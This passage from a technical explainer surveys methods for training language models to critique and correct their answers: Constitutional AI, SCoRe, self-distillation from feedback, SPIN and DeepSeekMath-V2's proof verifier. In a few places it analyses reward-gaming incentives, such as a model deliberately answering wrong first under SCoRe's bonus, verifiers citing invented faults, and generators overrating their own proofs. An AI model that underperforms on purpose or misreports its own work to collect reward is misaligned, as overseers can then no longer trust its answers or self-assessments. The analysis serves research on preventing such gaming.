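- A prewritten request tells the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
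- A second request tells it to remove the harmful content, and the model writes a new answer that advises against the hacking.
- The program joins the user's question to the new answer and leaves out the first answer and the critique.

The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on the answer to each of 182,831 prompts. Each round used one of 16 written principles, picked at random. They then trained a model on the roughly 730,000 revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers. In the notation of the first section, this training raises p(y₁ | x), the probability of giving the revised answer straight away. The model is not trained to revise, because no training example contains a first answer to revise.

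Human raters found the resulting model less harmful than the helpful one, but also less helpful. The critiques mattered little, since large models that revised their answers without writing a critique did about as well, and the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Most of the reduction in harm probably came from the human-written request to remove harmful content. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes training Claude with this method and then with reinforcement learning, in which an AI compared pairs of answers.

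### Why imitating corrections disappoints

A developer can teach a model to revise by collecting examples of a wrong answer followed by a right one and training the model to imitate them. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH benchmark. Before training, asking the model to revise its answers lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

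Training the model on its own successful revisions improved its first answers to 55.4%, but revision still lowered accuracy to 41.2%. Every training example had started with a wrong answer, so the model had no practice at leaving right ones alone. The researchers also tried pairing wrong answers with separately written right answers to the same problems. After this training, revision raised accuracy slightly, from 52.4% to 54.2%. When they added examples in which both answers were right, the model scored 55.0% before and after revision, and it neither corrected a wrong answer nor made a right one wrong.

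One problem is that the model's current mistakes differ from the recorded ones it trains on. In a test on code, training on paired answers raised a Gemini model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But revising its own programs lowered the trained model's accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%. On the maths problems, the model got better at correcting the recorded answers as training continued, but worse at correcting its own.

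The other problem is that the model learns to change almost nothing. Many of the trained models' second answers were exact copies of the first. Reinforcement learning solves the first problem because the model practises on its current mistakes, but it doesn't solve this one. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model for a correct second answer, both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow. A model can earn that reward on the training problems either by correcting its mistakes or by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it. When it gets a new problem wrong, though, it can recover only if it has learned to correct mistakes.

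### SCoRe, step by step

Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) to make repeating the first answer less rewarding. The model answers a problem, reads a message that there might be an error, and writes a second solution without writing a separate critique. The message is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong. A program checks both answers against the correct one during training, but not when people use the model.

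The first stage improves the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the two answers, each 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Leaving out a small general penalty on change, training maximises the average of

r₂ − β · KL(new first answers ‖ original first answers),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for changing the first answers. Because the model keeps making its usual mistakes on the first try, it can earn more only by improving the second.

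The second stage rewards both answers and relaxes the penalty on changing the first. It also adds a bonus of 10(r₂ − r₁) to the reward for the second answer. There are four possible outcomes:

| First answer → second answer | Reward for first | r₂ | Bonus | Total reward for second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 1 | +10 | 11 |
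| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus raises the difference in reward between a right and a wrong second answer from 1 point to 11, whatever the first answer was. The second answer therefore influences the training much more than the first.

This could encourage the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose, since a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 points in total and two right answers earn 2. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each answer only with its own reward, so the first answer earns 1 point if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, regardless of the second answer.

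In one of the paper's examples, the trained model has to find the remainder when 4 · 6 · 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplies the numbers to get 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. In its second solution, it replaces 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. The product is then 4 · 6 · 1 = 24, and the model correctly answers 3.

### What SCoRe gained

Kumar and colleagues tested SCoRe on 500 MATH problems and on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They report fixed and broken answers as shares of all problems, and the table converts these shares into fixing and breaking rates.

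| Test and method | First accuracy | Revised accuracy | Fixing rate | Breaking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| MATH, Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 7% | 8% |
| MATH, training on paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |
| HumanEval, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17% | 9% |
| HumanEval, Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | 21% | 20% |
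| HumanEval, training on paired answers | 56.1% | 54.3% | 10% | 11% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 32% | 6% |

On MATH, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Most of this 15.6-point improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, as the share of wrong answers the model fixed rose only from 10% to 14.5%. Repair improved more on HumanEval, where the model fixed 32% of its wrong programs, up from 17%.

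Much of SCoRe's final score on MATH comes from better first answers. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers scored 61.8% on its first try, 2.6 points below SCoRe's score after revision, which requires writing a second solution. When the single-answer model was asked to revise, its accuracy fell to 59.4%. Both parts of SCoRe seem to contribute, since the gain from revision fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. But on 500 problems, each of these differences is only about ten answers.

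SCoRe also improved on voting alone, a comparison that many studies of self-correction omit. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. Further rounds of revision added little, perhaps because SCoRe had trained the model for only one round.

### How reasoning models came to check themselves

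Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often check it without being asked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how this behaviour appeared in R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The model wrote 16 solutions to each training question. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required layout, but did not reward checking.

The training program compares each solution's reward rᵢ with the rewards of the other solutions to the same question:

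Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

This number, called the advantage, sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that solution. Suppose all 16 solutions have the required layout and 4 of them are right. Each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

The advantage applies to every token of a solution. If the model writes "wait", finds an error and reaches the right answer, the update makes the whole sequence more probable, including the "wait". It does the same for a pointless check in a correct solution, which may be one reason models check so much.

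R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions grew longer and included more checks and alternative approaches, and at one point its use of "wait" rose suddenly. An intermediate version interrupted one solution to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and then started again. Training probably built on existing behaviour. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Verification Dilemma* that models already reflect occasionally before reinforcement learning, which makes them do it more often and apparently to better effect.

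### How often a check changes the answer

Most checks only confirm what the model has already written. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models to see what happened when a model kept reasoning after reaching an answer. More than 90% of these further passes ended with the same answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra reasoning used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

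These percentages understate how useful checking is, because a check can't correct an answer that is already right. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. If the program that detected first answers made no mistakes, further reasoning corrected about a fifth of the wrong first answers, after subtracting any right ones it made wrong.

Reinforcement learning improved the first answer far more than the checking. In one model with 7 billion weights, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the benefit of further reasoning by only 0.1. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that a model needs an extra incentive to learn to correct itself. Training on examples of correction also did little to teach it. Llama 3.1 8B corrected a wrong answer on its next try 5.3% of the time after training on solutions that all contained a successful correction,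 and 5.0% after training on solutions that contained none.

Long and colleagues found a similar pattern when models checked intermediate steps. About 85% to 95% of the checks only confirmed the step. The models also spent a larger share of their steps on reflection in an easier set of problems than in harder ones. Skipping the kinds of checks that had rarely found errors in the past reduced the number of tokens by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy.

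The corrections that models do make while reasoning are often useful. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counted an average of 19.1 checks of individual steps per solution, compared with 6.1 checks of a final answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step, a judge model rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as logically correct. Many of the replaced steps were therefore logically correct, though some of these may have followed from an earlier mistake. Of the replacements, 20% contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the original steps.

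Abandoning a whole approach seems to help less. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found changes of approach in 6.3% of more than a million solutions, mostly from small models. On maths problems, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights was right 14% of the time when it changed approach and 33% of the time when it didn't. Harder problems probably cause both changes of approach and wrong answers, but the changes were still associated with lower accuracy among solutions to the same problem. Changing approach did not become more helpful as training progressed.

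Asking the same model to reconsider its answers raised its accuracy on maths from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. When these two rates are equal, revision raises accuracy only if the model starts below 50%, so this result is little evidence that revision would help stronger models.

Training on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to open-ended work. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to write new test questions without copying existing ones. Reflecting on failed attempts raised their success rate, but in 85% of 567 reflection attempts they repeated the same kind of mistake. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

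Most of this evidence comes from older or smaller models, often ones whose full reasoning researchers can read. The strongest models of late 2026 may make better use of their checks.

### The trained skill in use

All of these methods change the weights only during training, so a reasoning model that corrects an arithmetic mistake in one conversation may repeat it in the next.

Developers can also improve a model's checking without training it. In *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models check their solutions using feedback from algebra and constraint-solving software. Their average accuracy on hard maths problems was 13.5 points higher than with the best competing method in the study.

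How often a model uses its trained skill also depends on the context. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took nearly finished solutions, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. The model was more likely to stop reasoning and less likely to use words associated with checking when irrelevant text or earlier conversation turns were added to the context. The weights and the partial solutions were the same, so the added text caused the difference.

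## Turning written criticism into better first answers

One wrong character can make a forty-line program fail. A reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise doesn't show which line was wrong. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, scores each answer against the average for the same question and applies that score to every token, so the thirty-nine correct lines get the same score as the wrong one. When all the answers fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from them.

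A failed program usually produces information about what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) shows an error message that reports a division by zero, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. A model with this message in its context can often repair the program. Several methods from 2026 use such text in training to make the model more likely to write a working program the first time.

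### Scoring an answer again after reading the feedback

Hübotter and colleagues call their method, published in January 2026, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Each training step has four parts:

- The model writes an answer y to a question x.
- A program runs the answer, or a person or another model reads it, and returns written feedback f.
- The same model reads the question and the feedback, and computes how probable each token of its old answer now is. It does not write a new answer, so this takes little time.
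- The update moves the predictions that the model makes without the feedback towards those it makes with it.

In the third part, the model acts as a self-teacher, whose advantage over the student is the feedback in its context. The loss adds up the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions at every position t in the answer:

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( p(· | x, prefixₜ) ‖ p(· | x, f, prefixₜ) ),

where prefixₜ is the part of the answer before position t and the dot stands for every possible next token. The training program treats the self-teacher's predictions as fixed numbers. Otherwise the update could also close the gap by teaching the model to ignore feedback.

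Lowering this loss amounts to reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for each possible token at each position:

Aₜ(token) = ln[ p(token | x, f, prefixₜ) / p(token | x, prefixₜ) ].

The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more probable and negative if it makes the token less probable.

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n because Python's `range` stops just before its second number. The feedback is "Don't include n", so the code should have been `list(range(1, n))`. To use invented probabilities, suppose that after `range(1, n` the model gives "+" a probability of 0.95 and ")" 0.05, and that the feedback changes these to 0.10 and 0.90. The advantage is ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 for "+" and ln(0.90/0.05) = +2.89 for ")". For "return", which the feedback does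 not affect, both probabilities might be 0.99, so the advantage is zero.

The update therefore acts mainly where the answer departed from the feedback, and it raises the probability of a bracket that the model never wrote. GRPO could only have lowered the probability of the whole function, including "return".

The same example shows a risk of training on feedback. The user had asked for the numbers from 1 to n, so the first answer was reasonable and the feedback changed the request. The loss doesn't measure whether the feedback is right, so after enough training on it, the model would leave out n for everyone who makes the original request.

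### What SDPO gained over a pass-or-fail reward

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems from early 2025. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

Training and testing appear to have used the same 131 problems, with half of the unit tests held back until the end. The scores therefore measure how well the model learned to solve those problems, not how well it would do on new ones. This doesn't make the comparison with GRPO unfair, since both methods had the same advantage, but it undermines the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% on the public leaderboard.

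Error messages explain only part of the gain. The self-teacher could also see a successful attempt by the same model at the same problem, and in the standard set-up it received the error message only when no attempt had succeeded. Hübotter and colleagues compared different kinds of feedback in slightly shorter runs:

| What the self-teacher saw | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test output, including error messages | 39.9% |
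| A successful attempt | 42.6% |
| Test output and successful attempts | 48.3% |
| The same, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

The student did no better with test output alone than with GRPO. Adding the failed attempt made the self-teacher three times as likely to reproduce the earlier failure. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested similarly repeated drafts still in their context.

The feedback helped even without separate advantages for each token. When the researchers averaged the advantages over each answer, so that all its tokens shared one advantage, as in GRPO, SDPO still scored higher than GRPO.

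The gap between the methods may be smaller than these figures suggest. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same model and benchmark in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* and measured 45.6% for GRPO and 47.3% for SDPO, a difference of about two problems instead of ten.

SDPO also needs a model that can use feedback in its context. It did worse than GRPO when training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The self-teacher also must not change too quickly. Accuracy reached 49.3% when the self-teacher used a slowly moving average of the student's weights. With the student's latest weights instead, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down.

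Studies conflict on whether self-distillation causes more forgetting than training on rewards. On tests of other abilities, the model's average score fell from 43.5% to 42.4% after SDPO and to 41.8% after GRPO. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of on-policy self-distillation, cites a study in which models learned several tasks in sequence and self-distillation caused more forgetting than training on pass-or-fail rewards. The two studies used different protocols, and nobody has yet settled which result holds more generally.

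### Training on the revision, or on the critique

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) proposed two other ways to use written criticism. The researchers started from ordinary multi-turn training, in which the model answers, reads a critique and answers again, earning a reward for each answer. They found that this improved the second answer, but usually improved the first little more than training on single answers did.

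We can see why using the notation from the first section. A reward for the revision changes p(y₁ | x, y₀, c), the probability of that revision when the critique is in the context. The first answer comes from p(y₀ | x), which that reward does not directly train. The model can earn the reward by getting better at following critiques, which does not help when there is no critique to follow.

Their first method treats the revision as if it had been a first answer. The model writes y₁ with the critique in its context, but the update changes p(y₁ | x), the probability of writing the same text from the question alone. Bai and colleagues had also trained a model on its revisions in this way. Song and colleagues add a weight:

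A = reward of the revision − average reward of the first answers.

Suppose 2 of 8 first answers are right, and the critiques make all 8 revisions right. GRPO would subtract the revisions' average reward from each revision's reward, giving each an advantage of zero. Subtracting the first answers' average reward instead gives each revision an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the model can learn from it.

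An exact calculation would also multiply by p(y₁ | x) / p(y₁ | x, y₀, c), because the model wrote the revision with the first answer and the critique in its context. This ratio becomes extreme over a long answer. If every token were 2% less probable without that context, the ratio for 200 tokens would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.02. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving the ratio out, which biases the updates slightly but makes them much less erratic.

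The second method trains the model to predict the critique of its answer, by adding −ln p(c | x, y₀) to the loss. The model does not have to apply the critique. Predicting critiques can help when the model rarely succeeds. The untrained model solved about one in a thousand Binary Matrix puzzles, which left few successes to learn from. But every failed attempt comes with a critique, and learning to predict its tokens changes weights that the model also uses to answer.

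Song and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The scores below are for first answers, without any critique. In Knights and Knaves, the solver must work out which speakers always lie.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, single answers | GRPO, multi-turn | Trained on revisions | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
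| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Story writing (1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both methods beat GRPO on every test, by a wide margin on two of the puzzles and a modest one on maths. AIME has only 30 problems, so a three-point gain means about one more problem solved. Binary Matrix is an exception to the claim about multi-turn training, because that training raised first-answer accuracy there to 95%.

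Training on revisions worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, almost thirty times as many as Llama, and its critiques probably contained knowledge that Llama lacked. The main comparison did not include a model trained directly on Qwen's answers, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on criticism itself.

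### Training the self-teacher

SDPO never trains the self-teacher to make better use of feedback. Li and colleagues argue that the teacher's guidance therefore stops improving as the student catches up. Their method, variational policy distillation, alternates between training the model as a teacher, with the feedback in its context, and training it as a student to match the teacher's predictions. Both roles share the same weights, and the student gets five updates for each teacher update.

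The teacher's update uses the number

r = β · ln[ p(y | x, f) / p(y | x) ],

where β is a constant. Apart from β, this is SDPO's advantage added up over the whole answer. The update raises r for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, so that feedback makes right answers more probable and wrong ones less so. Under plain SDPO, the gap in r between right and wrong answers shrank during training, but under the new method it grew.

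On LiveCodeBench, this raised accuracy from SDPO's 47.3% to 49.6%. On science questions, where successful attempts served as feedback, it averaged 77.2%, compared with 74.4% for SDPO and 73.1% for GRPO. The teacher's updates made training 30% to 55% slower.

On competition maths, however, SDPO's training collapsed and the new method only delayed the decline, so GRPO remained the best choice. Li and colleagues suspect that imprecise feedback does more damage in maths, where one flawed step can ruin an answer.

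### Who wrote the criticism

Most of these results depend on information from outside the model, although they are often described as self-improvement. The table sorts them by who wrote the criticism.

| Writer | Example | Information from outside |
|---|---|---|
| A program | SDPO on code | Test results and error messages |
| A larger model | Song and colleagues | The larger model's judgement |
| The model itself, given the answer | Li and colleagues on science questions | The letter of the correct option |
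| The model itself, unaided | Constitutional AI | None about the particular answer |

An error message describes a symptom, and the self-teacher still has to work out which tokens caused it. SDPO's results on code are therefore evidence that a model can locate some of its mistakes once a program has detected them, but not that it would have noticed them by rereading its code.

In an experiment that Li and colleagues describe as autonomous self-critique, Qwen3-8B received its failed attempt at a science question and the letter of the correct option, then wrote two or three sentences about what had gone wrong. Training on these critiques brought its average score to 74.9% with SDPO and 78.1% with the newer method, about the same as training with successful attempts as feedback. The model had to find the faulty reasoning itself, which is part of self-critique, but it did not have to decide whether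 its answer was wrong. Because the model had seen the correct option, its critiques may also point towards that option.

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar experiment on chemistry questions, in which the model could apparently see a reference answer when it wrote its feedback. At the best learning rates, the model learned as much as one trained on the reference answers and lost none of its earlier abilities.

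A method called SD-Zero gives the model less help. The model revises its answer knowing only whether it was right, according to *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar procedure. Learning to revise helped both an ordinary instruction-tuned model and a reasoning (or "thinking") model. The self-distillation that followed improved the instruction-tuned model but made the reasoning model worse. Even just knowing whether each answer was right is valuable outside information, because the model can then leave the right answers alone. Correct labels gave models the same advantage in the early self-correction studies that Huang and colleagues criticised.

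Constitutional AI comes closest to learning from unaided critiques, because the model judged its answers using only general written principles. In large models, however, the critiques did little to improve the revisions.

Training on every unaided revision would move p(y | x) towards q, the distribution of revised answers from the first section, so any gain or loss from revision would become permanent. A developer could keep only the revisions that pass a test, but that test would be external feedback.

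Song and colleagues also tried to train self-critique directly by rewarding the model when its own critique led to a correct revision. On maths, this added little to ordinary multi-turn training. Self-critique helped more after the model had also learned to predict the larger model's critiques, though the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

### What the extra information contributes

A student can improve under a better-informed teacher without learning from the extra information. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) examined this using worked solutions to maths problems instead of critiques. The teachers were frozen copies of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights.

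Giving the 8-billion-parameter teacher a solution raised its success rate from 0% to 58.6% on problems that the model had failed twelve times. Many of these successes depended heavily on the supplied text, and a third of the successes across all three model sizes closely reproduced it. The teachers also became much better at recovering from a student's error.

However, they were poor at recognising errors. When asked whether a partial answer was correct so far, they flagged only 13% to 25.5% of those that contained a mistake, even when given the solution. The two larger models flagged fewer mistakes with the solution than without it. A teacher may therefore steer an answer towards the right result without being able to identify the mistake.

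Qiu and Agarwal then trained students with teachers that were given only the problem. Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which it writes a separate block of reasoning, and in this comparison only the teachers used it. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 15.2 points higher with the uninformed teacher than with the informed one, and the 8-billion-parameter student scored 8.6 points higher. The students seem to have learned to do some of what the same model could already do in thinking mode, without writing the reasoning block.

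This explanation is less likely to apply to the code and science results of Li and colleagues, who switched thinking mode off throughout. If both roles have the same weights and mode, and neither has feedback, their predictions are identical and the loss is zero.

Qiu and Agarwal tested corrections more directly in a small pilot, training student models on verified corrections of faulty reasoning. The students became better at predicting such corrections but not reliably better at recovering from errors. When corrections replaced all the ordinary self-distillation, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on five maths competitions fell 7.25 points below its starting level.

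### Lost variety and lost doubt

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Robert and Qader cite an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%, as the model became more consistent and lost some of its rarer solutions.

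Using successful attempts as feedback can make a model's solutions less varied. Suppose a model solves a problem ten times, eight times with algebra and twice with geometry. If the program picks one success at random to show the self-teacher, it picks an algebraic one 80% of the time. The self-teacher then favours algebraic steps, the student writes more of them, and geometry becomes less likely in the next batch.

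Thinking models can lose accuracy as well. Kaur and colleagues trained five of them with full solutions in the self-teacher's context and tested them on three maths competitions, and all five got worse. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while an OLMo model fell only from 61.2% to 60.4%.

Showing the teacher the solution seems to have caused much of the harm. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a larger Qwen model as a teacher that was not given the solutions, its score rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the larger teacher was given the solutions, the score fell to 35.0%. Showing the self-teacher only the final answer also did less harm than showing it the full solution.

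A teacher that is given the solution has little need for words that express doubt. Suppose a student gives "wait" a probability of 0.20 at some point in its reasoning, and the informed teacher gives it 0.02 (these numbers are also invented). The advantage is ln(0.02/0.20) = −2.3, so training discourages the student from stopping to reconsider, which it may need to do because it doesn't have the solution. Kaur and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "maybe" had positive advantages under an uninformed teacher and negative ones under an informed teacher, and that the trained models used them less.

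The damage depended on how long the models could reason. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. They fell behind at limits above 32,000 tokens, where the originals gained from longer reasoning.

Hübotter and colleagues describe a similar change as an advantage. On one chemistry question, a model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong option. The model trained with SDPO chose the right one in 764 tokens. Both findings can be true because much of a model's checking is superfluous, as the studies of reasoning models found, but some of it corrects mistakes on hard problems. A teacher that already knows the answer is a poor guide to which checks the student needs.

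Training with a critique may be safer than training with a full solution. Robert and Qader report a comparison by Kara and Ersoy, whose critic model copied the correct steps of an answer word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Students trained with this feedback scored 5.3 points higher than students whose self-teacher was given a reference solution. The reference solution changed the teacher's predictions throughout the answer, even at correct steps, while the critique changed them mainly where the reasoning failed.

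### Search agents that did not absorb the feedback

Yang, Meng and Wen (2026), in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, applied a method like SDPO to a small Qwen model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The self-teacher received a successful attempt at the same question as feedback. The model often answered better with this attempt in its context, but the student did not catch up, and its success rate stayed near zero for much of the training.

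A question about whether Henri Leconte or Jonathan Stark had won more Grand Slam tennis titles suggests why. The successful attempt in the self-teacher's context already contained the search results, so the self-teacher could answer without searching. The student still had to find the evidence, and the self-teacher's predictions gave it little help. The attempt was also a questionable example to learn from. It included a search for both players that returned passages only about Stark, and it ended with the answer Stark without a second search for Leconte's record.

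The student's searches and reasoning increasingly followed fixed templates and had little to do with the question. The training signal also became scarcer because there were fewer successful attempts to use as feedback. Adding this kind of self-distillation to GRPO made GRPO's results worse.

Training with a slowly changing self-teacher partly avoided the failure. It raised the student's average score on seven sets of questions from 11.4% to 20.6%, but GRPO alone reached 34.8%. Search may not be the only cause of the failure, because the student was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Li and colleagues found that SDPO also collapsed on a base model answering science questions without search, probably because the model could not properly use the feedback in its context.

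## Training a generator and a critic against each other

In most of these methods, the feedback comes from a source that does not improve during training, such as an error message or a larger model with fixed weights. In a GAN, however, the discriminator trains alongside the generator. Several methods apply this idea to language models by training one model to write and another to criticise, each with its own reward.

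A critic that never changes keeps overrating the same kinds of wrong answers, and training makes the generator produce more of them. Suppose 50% of a generator's answers are right and 1% are wrong but persuasive, and the critic gives the right answers an average score of 0.90 and the persuasive wrong ones 0.99. If each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by e^score and then rescales, the persuasive wrong answers become more common than the right ones after 44 rounds. Retraining the critic could lower the 0.99 score, but only with evidence that those answers were wrong. The methods differ most in where this evidence comes from. They also differ in whether the two models compete or cooperate, a distinction that Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) use to classify such pairs in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*.

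### Human answers as the standard

An early method, SPIN, set a model against its own previous version. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They started with a model that had already trained on a set of example answers. In each round, the current version wrote its own answer y′ to every prompt x in the set, and training produced a new version that could tell y′ from the example answer y. The loss for each pair is ln(1 + e^(−d)), where

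d = λ · { ln[ p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x) ] − ln[ p_new(y′ | x) / p_old(y′ | x) ] }

and λ is a constant. The loss falls when the new version makes the example answer more probable and the old version's answer less probable. The new version then writes the answers for the next round. One network therefore plays both parts of a GAN, as the discriminator in one round and the generator in the next. The two versions compete, and the example answers are the anchor.

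The examples also limit how far the model can improve. Suppose they solve the summing problem with the formula 80% of the time and with the loop otherwise, while the model uses each method half the time. In 40% of pairs, the example uses the formula and the model uses the loop, and in 10% the reverse is true. The remaining pairs match and have no effect, so training favours the formula. Once the model also uses the formula 80% of the time, each kind of mismatch makes up 16% of the pairs and their effects cancel. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove more generally that SPIN's training objective reaches its optimum only when the model's distribution matches that of the examples.

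SPIN raised a 7-billion-weight model's average score on a public leaderboard from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas further ordinary training on the same examples had stopped helping. The paper describes the examples as human-annotated, but they came from UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT-generated dialogues, so the model was probably learning to resemble a stronger model more closely. In one dialogue, the example answer to a question about commuting in Southampton begins with a disclaimer about having no current data, while the model's own answer gives precise percentages.

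### Grading proofs

A critic could help a generator improve beyond the examples it learned from if the critic could judge answers that nobody has written before. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried this with mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Rewarding correct final answers does not work well for proofs because many have no final number to check, and a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

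The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A model called the verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematicians' grade and s′ is the verifier's, if its response had the required format.

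Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 receives full marks even if the fault it describes does not exist. To fix this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's critiques, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct grade based on an invented fault received little or no reward. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. The rise may overstate the improvement, because the meta-verifier that measured it was also used to calculate the reward.

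The generator needed a similar correction. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for both parts:

R = R_format · [ 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m ]

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the grade the generator gives itself, and m is the verifier's rating of that self-assessment. R_format is 1 if the layout is right and 0 otherwise. Some possible outcomes with the right layout are:

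| Verifier's grade, s | Generator's own grade, s′ | Rating of self-assessment, m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 (invented faults) | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

A generator that cannot prove a theorem gets a higher reward for saying so than for presenting a bad proof as correct. Failing on purpose would still lower its reward, because a good proof that it wrongly judges to be bad gets more than three times the reward of a bad proof with an honest assessment. The surest way to get a high reward is to find and fix errors before finishing the response.

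The formula does not train the generator to express degrees of confidence. If the generator has a 60% chance of a grade of 1 and a 40% chance of a grade of 0, then, ignoring m, it earns more on average by claiming 1 than by claiming 0.5.

### How the verifier and the generator take turns

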